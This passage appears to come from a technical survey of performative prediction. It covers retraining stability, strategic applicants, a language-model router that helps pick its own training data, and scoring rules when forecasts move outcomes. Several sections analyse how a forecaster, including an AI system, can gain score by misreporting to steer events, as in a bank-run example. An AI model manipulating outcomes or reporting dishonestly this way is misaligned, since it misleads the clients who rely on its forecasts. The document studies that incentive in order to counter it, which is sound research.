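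Their algebra could describe a video service that chooses a political slant θ between −2 and 2. Its audience's taste, z, then shifts to 0.75θ. The service's loss is θ²/2, the extra cost of making slanted videos, minus θz, the money they earn when they match the audience's taste, so a negative loss is a profit.

With no slant, the audience is neutral and the loss is zero. Any slant would lose money with that audience, so the neutral model is stable. With a slant of 2, the audience's taste becomes 1.5 and the service makes a profit of 1. If the service then retrains, its best slant for that audience is 1.5, which moves taste to 1.125 and cuts the profit to 0.56. Each further round brings both the slant and the profit closer to zero. The distance theorem allows a gap of up to 3 between the stable and optimal models, but every model is within 2 of neutral, so the theorem doesn't exclude any of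 them as the optimum.

If the audience's taste moved by less than half of any change in slant, the neutral model would have the lowest loss. If taste moves by between half and all of the change, retraining still settles on the neutral model, but that model has the highest loss. Miller and colleagues prove that allowing more extreme models can make the gap in loss between the stable model and the best one arbitrarily large. Viewers may still be better off with the neutral service.

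Perdomo reaches a similar result with squared error, which measures forecasting error, unlike the loss in that example. The forecaster's record in this case looks almost perfect. Suppose a website publishes the chance that a fundraising project will reach its goal, and backers follow the forecast closely. The actual chance is one percentage point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point lower if it is above 50%.

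| Forecast | Actual chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.010 |
| 20% | 21% | 0.166 |
| 50% | 51% | 0.250 |
| 50.1% | 49.1% | 0.250 |
| 80% | 79% | 0.166 |
| 100% | 99% | 0.010 |

No single forecast is exactly right, but if the website tosses a coin for each project to choose between publishing 50% and 50.1%, the average forecast and the success rate are both 50.05%. Perdomo shows that a mixture like this passes every calibration test that treats nearly equal forecasts nearly alike, with an error that approaches zero as the two forecasts get closer. Testing the 50% forecasts separately would show that they are one point too low.

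This record can't separate successful projects from unsuccessful ones, because every project gets nearly the same forecast. It explains none of the variation in outcomes, and its loss of 0.25 is the highest any forecast can have here. Publishing 0% for every project would be wrong by one percentage point and have a loss 25 times lower, but it would cause nearly all the projects to fail. Publishing 100% would have the same low loss and make nearly all of them succeed.

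Stricter forms of calibration have the same problem. Multicalibration requires forecasts to be right on average within each of many groups as well as overall. For yes-or-no outcomes, Perdomo proves that a forecaster who meets a suitable version of this standard is also performatively stable under squared error. A buyer who demands calibrated forecasts is therefore asking for stability, with no assurance that the loss is low.

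These examples prove that stability guarantees little by itself, but they don't show how often stable models perform badly in practice. Miller and colleagues ran two sets of simulations. In a regression problem, retrained models came close to the lowest loss when the data reacted weakly to the model, but had much higher loss when the reaction was strong. In a credit-scoring simulation, retrained models were clearly less accurate than models trained to minimize performative risk, even when applicants barely reacted. Field evidence is scarce. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) reports that most experiments take an existing dataset and add an invented reaction to the model. One open problem listed in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) is to find natural settings where stable and optimal models coincide.

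### Honest numbers or a lower loss

Stability is much easier to check than optimality. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a test for stability in which one collects data while the model is in use, fits the best model to those data, and sees whether it beats the current one. Checking optimality requires knowing how every alternative model would perform on the data it would produce if used, which generally can't be learned from the current data.

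Stable forecasts are also more useful to people who make their own decisions. Someone deciding whether to bet on the coin needs to know that it has a 75% chance of landing heads. A forecast of 83% would mislead them, even though it has a lower expected squared error. Stable forecasts have this advantage only if the model is flexible enough to express the right answer. A stable model is just the best of the available models on its own data, so if a lender's software must give every applicant the same forecast, the stable forecast will be right on average but wrong for most applicants.

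Sometimes no stable forecast exists. On the bridge where the city sends traffic officers whenever the forecast reaches 50%, every forecast is wrong once published. The forecast with the lowest squared error is 50%, although the bridge then jams on only 20% of days.

Kehrenberg and colleagues argue that the organisation using a model usually wants the lowest performative risk, and treat stability mainly as an easier-to-reach substitute. This is reasonable when the loss measures what the organisation cares about. For example, a firm that pays for every late delivery has good reason to choose forecasts that lead to fewer late deliveries. But squared error measures only how far forecasts are from outcomes, so minimising it can push outcomes in either direction.

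Suppose the lender also serves a riskier group, with R(p) = 0.25 + 0.6p. Both groups react equally strongly to the forecast, but 25% of the riskier group defaults even when the lender forecasts a default risk of zero.

| Group | Forecast | Actual default | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 0% | 4% | 0.04 |
| Safer | 10% (stable) | 10% | 0.09 |
| Safer | 100% | 64% | 0.36 |
| Riskier | 0% | 25% | 0.25 |
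| Riskier | 62.5% (stable) | 62.5% | 0.234 |
| Riskier | 100% | 85% | 0.15 |

The lowest loss comes with the fewest defaults in the safer group but the most in the riskier group, because outcomes are easier to predict when 85% of borrowers default than when 25% do. Choosing the stable forecast doesn't reliably serve borrowers' interests either, since it leaves 62.5% of the riskier group in default.

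A forecast can be both stable and optimal and yet be terrible for the people concerned. In an example from Miller and colleagues, any forecast of the average outcome comes true, and the outcomes vary more when the forecast is higher. A teacher's class would fit this example if the students' average mark and the standard deviation of their marks both always equalled the forecast. A forecast of 50 would then have an expected squared error of 2,500, and a forecast of 10 would have one of 100. Every forecast is stable, but only a forecast of zero is optimal, because every student then gets exactly zero and the forecast has no error.

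### Putting the outcome into the loss

One remedy, which Miller and colleagues suggest for a lender that wants accurate forecasts and a low default rate, is to add a penalty for bad outcomes to the loss. If the lender adds 0.2 times the default rate to the squared error, the total for the riskier group is 0.30 at a forecast of 0% and 0.32 at a forecast of 100%. The optimal forecast therefore switches from 100% to 0%, and the group's default rate falls from 85% to 25%.

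The penalty does not change the stable forecast, which remains 62.5%. Once the lender has collected its records, the number of defaults in them is fixed, so the penalty adds the same amount to every model's loss. Miller and colleagues point out that such a penalty therefore has no effect on ordinary retraining. An organisation that wants its model to improve outcomes has to anticipate how people will respond.

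*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) contrasts squared error, which rewards accuracy whatever the outcome, with the loss 1 − y, where y is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one. The second loss ignores the forecast's accuracy and rewards only good outcomes. The paper's main example is a school early warning system like Wisconsin's, where a forecast that a student will drop out looks wrong if the resulting help works.

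Kim and Perdomo also object to fixing the loss before training. A school may want to compare several aims, and under the standard framework it would have to train a new model for each one. They propose instead a model that estimates the chance of a good outcome, p(x, d), for each student x and each possible decision d. The school can then choose a loss and pick the decision that minimises it according to those estimates. They call such a model a performative omnipredictor if it works well for a collection of losses.

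Suppose a school has equal numbers of two types of student and can offer either tutoring or mentoring. Tutoring gives the first type a 70% chance of graduating and the second type a 30% chance, while mentoring does the reverse. The omnipredictor contains these four numbers. If the school uses the loss 1 − y, it gives each type the help that suits it, and 70% graduate. Squared error doesn't distinguish this policy from the opposite one, because correct forecasts of 70% and 30% both have an expected loss of 0.21.

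A simple model would miss this pattern even with good data. If the school assigned help at random, half the students of each type would graduate, and so would half of those who received each kind of help. A logistic regression (a common model for yes-or-no outcomes) that gives student type and help separate effects would forecast a 50% chance of graduating for every student. Kim and Perdomo use an example of this form to show why fitting an ordinary model to randomised data may not be enough.

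Students differ in thousands of ways, so in practice no school could learn every probability exactly. Kim and Perdomo prove that a school can choose good decision rules without doing so. The school lists the losses it may care about and the decision rules it wants to match. The model then has to estimate the average loss accurately under each rule on the list and under the rules that the model recommends. If every estimate is within some margin of the truth, the recommended rule's loss is at most twice that margin above the loss of the best rule on the list. This is because the recommended rule has the lowest estimated loss, and the estimates for the two rules can each be off by at most one margin.

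Training repeatedly finds a loss and a rule for which the model's estimate is wrong, then corrects the model. The size of the resulting model depends on the complexity of the losses, rules and decisions, but not on that of the students' responses. The number of records needed grows slowly with the number of losses and rules, so adding another aim requires few extra records.

The guarantee has several conditions. The school needs records in which it assigned decisions at random, which may mean withholding help from students who need it. The number of possible decisions must be finite, and the school needs more data as that number grows. The decision may affect a student's outcome but not the features the model uses, so the guarantee doesn't cover loan applicants who rearrange their finances to get a better score. Each person's outcome must also not depend on decisions about other people. Kehrenberg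 and colleagues note that this condition would fail if a school had too few tutors, so that helping one student left less help for another.

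## Training a model whose data react to it

When a model's accuracy slips, organisations usually retrain it on recent data. If the model helped to produce those data, the retrained model will change the data that come next. Repeated retraining may settle on a stable model, but an organisation that wants the lowest loss usually has to try several models on people.

### Why retraining often settles

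The simplest version of retraining is repeated risk minimisation. The organisation puts a model into use, collects the resulting data, fits the model with the lowest loss on those data, and starts again. In symbols,

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θₜ)).

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that this converges to a single stable model if the data react weakly enough. Their condition uses the sensitivity, ε, and the curvature of the loss, γ, both from the previous section, along with the loss's smoothness, β, which is the most its slope can change per unit of movement in the data. A loss with γ above zero is called strongly convex.

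Suppose the current model is at distance d from the stable one. Its data then differ from the stable model's data by at most εd. The slope of the loss at the stable model's parameters is zero on the stable model's data, so it is at most βεd on the current data. Since the slope changes by at least γ per unit of distance, the lowest point of the loss on the current data is at most βεd/γ from the stable model. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance by at most εβ/γ, and retraining converges if ε is below γ/β.

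For a single forecast under squared error, β equals γ, so the limit on the response function's slope is 1. The table shows four lenders that start by predicting a 20% default rate and have a stable forecast of 10%.

| Slope of response | First forecast | Second | Third | Fourth | Retrainings needed to get within 0.1 points of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 20% | 10.8% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 2 |
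| 0.6 | 20% | 16% | 13.6% | 12.2% | 10 |
| 0.9 | 20% | 19% | 18.1% | 17.3% | 44 |
| 1.1 | 20% | 21% | 22.1% | 23.3% | never |

The Mexican credit card experiment gives a rough slope estimate of 0.08, at which two retrainings are enough for the forecasts to settle. With a slope of 1.1, the forecasts keep rising until they reach 100%.

### When retraining never settles

Retraining can fail if a small change in the forecast can make the outcomes jump. Suppose every outcome is 0 when the model's forecast is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. If the model forecasts 1, every outcome is 0, so retraining produces a forecast of 0. Every outcome is then 1, and the next model forecasts 1 again. The forecasts alternate forever, and more data won't help, because no stable forecast exists.

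Retraining can also fail when the data barely react, if the loss has no curvature. Suppose a fund can bet up to $1 million for or against a share, and a full bet moves the price against the fund by an average of 1%. After the fund bets $1 million for the share, the data show a 1% fall, so the retrained model bets $1 million against it. The share then rises by 1%, and the fund switches back. It loses an average of $10,000 each time, although not betting is stable and would lose nothing. The fund would still alternate if its effect on the price were a hundred times smaller. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) uses a loss of this form to show how retraining can go wrong.

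The fund can sometimes fix this by moving only a small step towards the best bet each time. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) prove in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* that small steps can also fail if the loss isn't strongly convex, however weakly the data react. Even with a strongly convex loss, small steps can fail once ε reaches γ/β.

A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters. Two networks with very different parameters can also make the same predictions, so distance between parameters is a poor guide to how differently people will react. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel instead measure how much the data change when the predictions change. This lets them prove convergence without assuming that the loss is convex in the parameters.

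### Applicants who adapt to the model

People may change their data to get a better prediction, a problem researchers call strategic classification. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) reviews the field, which began with a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues. The usual model is a game in which an institution announces a decision rule and each applicant then chooses which features to report, weighing the value of a better decision against the effort or expense of changing them.

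Suppose a lender approves everyone with a score of at least 600. A loan is worth $300 to an applicant, and each extra point costs $10 to obtain. Applicants with true scores between 570 and 600 will pay to reach 600. If the lender knows these figures, it can raise the cut-off to 630, which only people with a true score of at least 600 will reach. The lender now approves the people it wanted to approve, but those with true scores between 600 and 630 must spend up to $300 on changes that don't make them more likely to repay.

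Hardt and colleagues showed that an institution can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule under some assumptions about how hard it is for applicants to change their data, but may be unable to learn one under others. Most of this research assumes that applicants know the rule and respond perfectly, and that the institution knows how hard each change is for them. Podimata notes that people seldom have full information about institutions' rules.

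People can adapt to a model by gaming it or by improving the outcome it predicts. A student who studies more to get into a university becomes a better candidate, while one who moves to a weaker school for a higher class rank doesn't. To encourage improvement, an institution has to know which features cause the outcome, and ordinary retraining doesn't reveal this.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues tested retraining on simulated loan applicants who change their features to improve their scores. The simulation uses 18,357 real borrower records with ten features each and a logistic regression that predicts default. If the model gives a feature the weight w, changing it by m improves the applicant's score by wm. The simulation subtracts a penalty of m²/(2ε) from this gain, so the best change is m = εw. The simulator's code, in the WhyNot software library, applies this change only to features that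 applicants can alter. Each round starts from the original records, and the changes don't affect who defaults.

Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to settle when ε was large enough. But it could also settle far above the theorem's limit, γ/β. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues put that limit at about 0.01 for this problem, yet retraining still reached a stable model at ε = 100, 10,000 times the limit. An organisation that exceeds the limit should therefore check whether successive models get closer together before concluding that retraining won't work. The simulation is weak evidence about real lending, because the researchers invented the applicants' reactions and left out any effect of the loan on repayment.

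### Training for the data a model will produce

Retraining treats the current data as fixed. Izzo and colleagues introduced performative gradient descent, which also accounts for how the next model will change the data. Ordinary gradient descent calculates the slope of the loss and moves the parameters a small step downhill. Izzo and colleagues split the slope of the performative risk into one part for learning from the current data, which is the only part retraining uses, and one for steering future data.

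The coin from the previous section shows the difference. At the stable value, θ = 0.25, the learning part is zero, so retraining stops. The steering part is −0.1, so a higher θ would lower the loss by changing the coin's bias. Performative gradient descent therefore continues to the optimal value of 1/3.

The forecaster has to estimate the steering part by comparing models already used. The coin landed heads 74% of the time at θ = 0.20 and 75% at θ = 0.25, so the estimated chance of heads rises by 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 per unit of θ. Because the two models are so close together, estimating this reaction to within 0.1 either way would take nearly 60,000 tosses with each. Models five times as far apart would need a twenty-fifth as many tosses, but the forecaster would have to use a worse model during the test, and the estimate would be less accurate if the coin's response were not linear.

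The method also requires the developer to know the general form of the data, for example that they follow a normal distribution whose mean shifts. It needs at least as many past models as there are parameters, so a 1,000-parameter model released weekly would need 19 years of history. In simulations that met these conditions, performative gradient descent had lower loss than retraining in small steps, by about 9% on a spam-filtering problem and by more than 90% on a regression problem.

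Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method. The developer first releases a series of randomly chosen models, records the data that each one produces, and estimates the distribution map. The developer then uses this estimate to search for the best model, without releasing any more. Their version assumes that the data shift in proportion to the model's parameters. If the real response levels off or reverses, the search may choose a model whose predicted benefits don't exist.

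When the assumption holds, the two-stage method can need much less data than a general search method that uses only each model's loss. To get within Δ of the lowest loss with d parameters, the two-stage method needs a number of records proportional to d/Δ, while the general method needs a number proportional to d²/Δ². In the credit simulation, the two-stage method converged after a few thousand records, but the general method hadn't fully converged after a million.

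The two-stage method also beat retraining at ε = 0.0001, but probably not because it used the applicants' response. Applicants barely changed their features at that setting, so the stable and optimal models should have been almost the same. More likely, the retraining methods, which adjusted the model in small steps, hadn't finished learning.

A third approach limits people's exposure to bad models during the search. In *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022) measure this exposure as regret, the total loss of all the models used minus what the best model would have lost over the same period. Their method uses the data from each release to rule out other models. The developer can calculate another model's loss on those data, and that model's performative risk differs from the result by at most Lε times its distance from the released model,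 where L is again the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data.

For the coin, L is 1 and ε is 0.2. The stable model forecasts 75% heads and has a performative risk of 0.1875. On the stable model's data, a model that forecasts 100% heads has a loss of 0.25. The two forecasts differ by 0.25, so the coin's reaction could reduce this loss by at most 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The 100% model's performative risk is therefore at least 0.20, which is higher than the stable model's, so the forecaster can reject it without trying it. With enough tosses, the forecaster can rule out every forecast below 55% or above 95% after using the stable model once.

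Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that when the data hardly react, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of releases. Stronger reactions require more exploration, especially in models with many parameters. The developer also needs an upper bound on ε, and one that is too low could lead the method to rule out the best model. The models that the method tries still affect the people they are used on.

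All three methods are designed to influence outcomes in ways that reduce the loss, so choosing a loss also means choosing what should happen to people. If the lender in the previous section used performative gradient descent on its riskier borrowers, the forecast would rise from the stable value of 62.5% to 100%, and the default rate would rise to 85%.

The strength of the response also affects whether a gradual search finds the lowest performative risk. Miller and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on how the data change, the performative risk has only one local minimum if ε is below γ/2β, half the limit for retraining. For the lenders in the table above, this lower limit is a slope of ½. At slopes between ½ and 1, retraining would settle, but a gradual search could end at either extreme, depending on where it started.

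### Confidence intervals for a moving target

Each round of retraining uses a limited sample, so the fitted model contains some random error. When predictions influence outcomes, that error also affects the next round's data. A lender that happens to overestimate risk will charge higher interest, which leads to more defaults, so the next model will retain part of the error.

Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, calculate how this error accumulates. For a model with one parameter, the variance of the error follows

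Vₜ₊₁ = g²Vₜ + v,

where v is the variance due to the current sample, and g is how far the next fitted model moves per unit of change in the current one. For a lender with a slope of 0.6 and equally large samples, V approaches v/(1 − 0.36), or about 1.56v. A correct confidence interval is then 25% wider than one based on the latest sample alone. At a slope of 0.08, the difference is less than 1%.

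Gao and colleagues simulated each of four systems 10,000 times. The table shows how often the 95% confidence intervals contained the stable model's parameters.

| System | Fitted once | Retrained, latest sample's error only | Retrained, earlier errors included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, weak feedback | 82% | 95% | 95% |
| Lending, strong feedback | 4% | 92% | 97% |
| Help for students | 80% | 96% | 97% |
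| Language model router | 85% | 99% | 99% |

Fitting once did badly because the next model depends on data produced under the starting model, and it may be far from the stable model. Earlier errors mattered much less, except under strong feedback. Some intervals were wider than necessary because Gao and colleagues added a margin for the remaining distance to the stable model.

### A language model that helps choose its own training data

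Some developers train language models on answers that an earlier version generated and selected. The router in the table is a simple case. Gao and colleagues used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with a fast mode and a slow mode. The router chose a mode separately for each of five attempts at a question. A scoring rule picked the best answer, and the router then trained on which mode had produced it.

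This can reinforce the router's existing bias toward one mode. If the two modes were equally good and the router sent four of every five attempts to the slow mode, the slow mode would produce the best answer about 80% of the time. The data would then appear to favor the slow mode only because the router had used it more often.

The questions were mathematical word problems and common-sense questions. Each answer scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, minus 0.1 for every 1,000 tokens (pieces of text) the model generated. At the stable point, the router sent 53% of attempts to the slow mode, up from 50%, and the average score rose from 0.483 to 0.500. Nearly all the improvement came from mathematics, where the score rose from 0.413 to 0.452.

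But the slow mode averaged 0.71 on the mathematics questions and the fast mode only 0.11. The router could send up to 90% of attempts to the slow mode, which would have scored about 0.65. It stopped at 56%, at least partly because its training loss penalised large parameters, which pulled it towards an even split. Retraining had therefore settled on a router that was far from the best possible one. The experiment kept the language model fixed and retrained only a router with five features, so it doesn't show what happens when a model's own parameters change in response to its output.

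### How often to retrain and what to record

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compared releasing a new model after every record with collecting more records between releases. Immediate release learned faster when the data reacted weakly to the model, but waiting worked better when they reacted strongly. In the credit simulation, immediate release did better than waiting at ε = 0.001 and much worse at ε = 100.

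Waiting also reduces the number of times people have to adjust to a new model. According to the paper's bounds, reducing the squared distance from the stable model a hundredfold takes about 100 times as many releases if each uses one record. If the number of records grows with the square of the round number, the same reduction takes about 10 times as many releases but about 1,000 times as many records. In the experiments, collecting fewer records per release made faster progress at first, so a developer could start with frequent releases and then collect more data for each one.

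The lender must also wait long enough for people to respond. Suppose the first lender lowers its forecast from 20% to 10%, which eventually reduces default from 16% to 10%. If only half of this fall has happened after a month, a lender that measures default then will estimate a slope of 0.3 instead of 0.6 and wrongly conclude that the stable forecast is about 14% instead of 10%. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) adapts performative gradient descent to this problem by treating the data as a result of both the current model and the population's earlier state. The lender can also check whether default rates have levelled off before it retrains.

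For each prediction, the organisation should save the model version, the features, the forecast, the resulting action and the eventual outcome, with dates. Keeping each version's data separate lets it estimate how the data respond to the model. The organisation should also save the probability of any choice the system makes at random. Gao and colleagues could calculate how the router's choices affected its training data because they knew these probabilities. Without the probabilities, they would have had to release a slightly altered version of the model for each parameter and collect new data from each version.

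## Scoring a forecaster whose report moves the outcome

An organisation that trains its own model can choose how the model learns from its data, while one that buys forecasts from an analyst or an AI company mainly controls how it pays for them. Statisticians have known since the 1950s how to pay for forecasts in a way that rewards honesty, but their methods work only if the forecast can't affect the event.

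### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule awards points to a forecaster based on the forecast probabilities and the actual outcome. Higher scores are better, whereas lower losses are better. Awarding the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome encourages exaggeration. An analyst who thinks a bill has a 70% chance of passing would expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points for saying so, but 0.70 points for claiming it is certain to pass.

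A scoring rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. The two best-known examples are

logarithmic score: S(p, i) = ln pᵢ

quadratic score: S(p, i) = 2pᵢ − (p₁² + … + pₙ²),

where i is the outcome that happened and pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave it. Developers train language models to predict text with the negative of the logarithmic score. For a yes-or-no event, the quadratic score is 1 minus twice the squared error, so the two measures always rank forecasts in the same order.

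Under the quadratic score, the analyst expects 0.58 points for reporting 70%, 0.56 for 80% and 0.40 for 100%. In general, if the actual chance is q, reporting p instead of q lowers the expected score by 2(p − q)² points, which is zero only when p = q. Under the logarithmic score, the expected score falls by the sum of qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) over the outcomes, which is also zero only for the honest report.

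Both calculations assume that q does not depend on what the analyst reports. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in a 1956 paper on scoring rules, and that most later work also relies on it.

### Why predictable outcomes score better

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) drop the assumption in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. Their forecaster, which may be a person or an AI system, knows the response function R and chooses the report with the highest expected score, taking into account the report's effect on the outcome. (A later section discusses whether a trained AI system would do this.) They call a report honest if it is a fixed point of R.

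An honest forecaster scores higher on average when the event is easier to predict. Under the quadratic score, an honest report of p gets an average of p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.50 for a 50% chance, 0.82 for 90% and 1 for a certainty. This average is the honest score, G(p). Under any strictly proper rule, the graph of G curves upwards, so at least one end is higher than the middle.

The same graph gives the score of a dishonest report. Draw the tangent to the curve at the reported probability p. The expected score is the height of that tangent at the actual probability q:

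S(p, q) = G(p) + G′(p)(q − p).

An upward-curving graph lies above its tangents, so if q is fixed, the forecaster can't do better than report q. If the report can move q, the forecaster also gains by pushing q in the direction the tangent rises.

The tangent's slope, G′(p), is the forecaster's score if the event happens minus the score if it doesn't. A forecaster who reports 90% gets 0.98 points if the event happens and −0.62 if it doesn't, a difference of 1.6. The forecaster therefore has the same incentive to make the event happen as someone who owns contracts worth 1.6 points if it does, even though the client only meant to reward accuracy.

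### A forecast that causes a bank run

In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. As in Diamond and Dybvig's model, more than one forecast can come true. If the published chance of a run is p, the actual chance is

R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

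The last term is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so these are the three honest reports.

| Report | Actual chance of a run | Quadratic score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 | −0.316 |
| 10% (honest) | 10% | 0.820 | −0.325 |
| 60% (honest) | 60% | 0.520 | −0.673 |
| 90% (honest) | 90% | 0.820 | −0.325 |
| 97% | 93.6% | 0.878 | −0.252 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 | minus infinity |

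Under the quadratic score, a forecaster does best by reporting that a run is certain. Reporting certainty instead of an honest 90% raises the chance of a run to 94.6%. This makes the outcome more predictable, which adds 0.078 points to the expected score, while the exaggeration subtracts only 0.006.

The best report at the low end is about 3%, which scores 0.844, so the forecaster does better by causing a run than by preventing one. The score doesn't depend on whether runs are good or bad. The difference arises because readers follow a forecast of 100% slightly more closely than a forecast of 0%, so the first is wrong 5.4% of the time and the second 8.1%.

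The logarithmic score rules out a claim of certainty, because a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens loses infinitely many points. But it doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. The report with the highest expected score is about 97%, which still makes a run more likely than any honest report would.

### How far the best report is from the truth

At a best report between 0 and 1, a small change in either direction can't improve the expected score, so the slope of the expected score is zero:

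G″(p)(R(p) − p) + G′(p)R′(p) = 0.

The first term is the gain from making the report more accurate, and the second is the gain from steering the outcome. At a fixed point the first term is zero, so the fixed point can be the best report only if the second is zero too. This requires either that the honest score is at its flat minimum (50% for the quadratic score) or that a small change in the report doesn't affect the outcome. Neither is true for the bank at the honest forecast of 90%, where raising the report by one percentage point raises the expected score by about 0.01.

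Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the response function is smooth and picked at random from a broad enough class, the best report has zero probability of being a fixed point strictly between 0% and 100%. The proof doesn't rule out a best report of 0% or 100% that is also a fixed point.

An error that is almost never zero may still be tiny. Rearranging the equation gives its size:

p − R(p) = R′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p).

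For the quadratic score, the error is the slope of the response function times p − ½, so it is at most half the slope. The Mexican credit card experiment suggested a slope of about 0.08 for a lender, which limits the error to four percentage points. For the logarithmic score, the limit is about 0.22 times the slope, or less than two points for the lender. For more than two outcomes, the paper proves a similar limit, equal to the forecaster's influence times the steepness of the honest score, divided by that score's curvature.

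A report can be close to the truth and still be far from the nearest honest report. If the response function's slope is never more than s, and s is below 1, the best report's distance from the fixed point is at most its error divided by 1 − s. As s approaches 1, this bound becomes too loose to be useful. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 0.024 + 0.97p for forecasts up to 80%, and stays at 80% for higher ones. The only honest report is 80%, which has a quadratic score of 0.68. A report of 0% leads to a run only 2.4% of the time and scores 0.952. Someone who checked the forecaster's record would find an error of 2.4 points and might not suspect that the only fully accurate forecast was 80 points away. In this case, depositors are much better off with the inaccurate forecast because it makes a run much less likely.

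### Better rules for two outcomes, but not for three

Given the formula for the error, one remedy is to use a scoring rule whose honest score is very curved compared with its slope. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential curve, such as G(p) = e^(Kp)/K. The ratio G′/G″ is then 1/K everywhere, so the error is at most the slope of the response function divided by K, and the client can make the error arbitrarily small by choosing a large enough K. With K = 50, the bank forecaster's best report is 92.7%, and the actual chance of a run is 91.6%.

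The drawback is that the penalty for misreporting depends heavily on the actual chance. With K = 50, the rule penalizes the same misreport about 485 million times as heavily when the actual chance is 70% as when it is 30%. No client could pay a human forecaster on that scale, and an AI system trained this way might learn to predict high probabilities well and low ones badly. The paper proves that, with two outcomes, every rule that guarantees a small error has this problem, and that the disparity grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

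The exponential rule also makes the forecaster favour the highest fixed point. Reversing the curve, so that G(p) = e^(K(1−p))/K, makes the forecaster favour the lowest one instead. The bank forecaster then reports about 8.9%, and the chance of a run is 9.6%. A client who knew which outcome was worse could choose the rule that steers away from it, if they could tolerate the uneven stakes.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error as small as the client wants for every response function with a given limit on its slope. This is because the forecaster can misreport the chance of one outcome to change the chance of another. Suppose candidate A has a 60% chance of winning an election, and B and C have 20% each. A's supporters are more likely to vote if B looks like a serious threat. For every percentage point that the forecaster moves from C to B in the report, A's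 actual chance rises by half a point, and B's and C's each fall by a quarter of a point.

An honest forecast of 60% for A, 20% for B and 20% for C has an expected quadratic score of 0.44. If the forecaster instead reports 60%, 30% and 10%, the actual chances become 65%, 17.5% and 17.5%, and the expected score rises to 0.46. The report for A hasn't changed, but A is now more likely to win, which raises the expected score by more than the errors about B and C lower it.

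A different rule could penalize this misreport more heavily, but it would penalize another one only lightly. With three outcomes, the honest score is a surface with contour lines, like a hill on a map. A misreport along a contour is penalized only lightly where the contour is nearly straight, and the proof shows that every proper rule has such a stretch. The forecaster gains from a misreport in that direction if it makes the outcome more predictable. The error that no rule can avoid shrinks only in proportion to the forecaster's influence. But when that influence is weak, the proof guarantees an error of only about 1.3% of it, so rules much better than the quadratic score may exist.

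### Simulated forecasters

Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasters with linear response functions to see how large the errors might be. For two outcomes and slopes up to one half, the error reached its theoretical limit in some cases, under both the quadratic and the logarithmic score. At higher slopes the worst error was smaller, because the outcome followed the forecast so closely that almost any report came true.

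They then generated 1,000 random response functions for events with five possible outcomes and calculated the best report under the quadratic score. They abandoned 52 cases that took more than two minutes to solve. In the remaining 948, the best report was on average 0.100 away from the actual probabilities and 0.152 away from the fixed point. A distance of 0.100 is equivalent to moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another. A quarter of the errors were below 0.042 and a quarter were above 0.138.

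The size of the error correlated somewhat more strongly with the fixed point's distance from an even split between the outcomes (0.41) than with the forecaster's influence (0.31). When an event is already fairly predictable, the forecaster has a larger stake in one outcome, and so more to gain from steering the result.

These are toy models, and the averages are little evidence about real forecasts. The response functions were random matrices that the forecaster knew exactly, and the forecast's influence on the outcome was large. The paper's regression lines imply an average influence of about 0.56, seven times the rough slope from the Mexican experiment. The error would generally be smaller with less influence.

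### Fining the forecaster

Clients can also investigate a forecaster they suspect of misreporting, for example by obtaining its internal documents. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds a fine to the score. The expected fine grows with the distance between the report and the original probability of the event.

In one of Chan's two models, the actual chance moves towards the forecast. Suppose an event initially has a 70% chance, and the forecast has a weight of 20% in the final chance. Under squared error, the best report without a fine is 76.7%, and the actual chance becomes 71.3%. An expected fine equal to the square of the exaggeration lowers the best report to 72.5%, and a fine five times as large lowers it to 70.7%. Chan proves that no fine, however large, eliminates the exaggeration as long as the client also uses a strictly proper score, except when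 the original chance is exactly 50%.

The proposed solution is to pay the forecaster a flat fee and keep the fine. Only the fine then depends on the report, so the forecaster does best by reporting the original probability. This might work for a salaried analyst, but it requires an investigator who can tell how far the report is from the truth, and anyone who could tell that would have little need for the forecast. Chan also notes that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

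The fine creates another problem in the second model, where a confident forecast pushes the chance back towards 50%, as when supporters of a sure winner don't bother to vote. If a candidate's original chance is 90%, publishing 90% lowers it to about 64%, while publishing 78% would make it 78%. Chan treats 90% as the honest report, so a forecaster would be fined for publishing 78%, even though that forecast would be accurate.

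### Holding the outcome fixed

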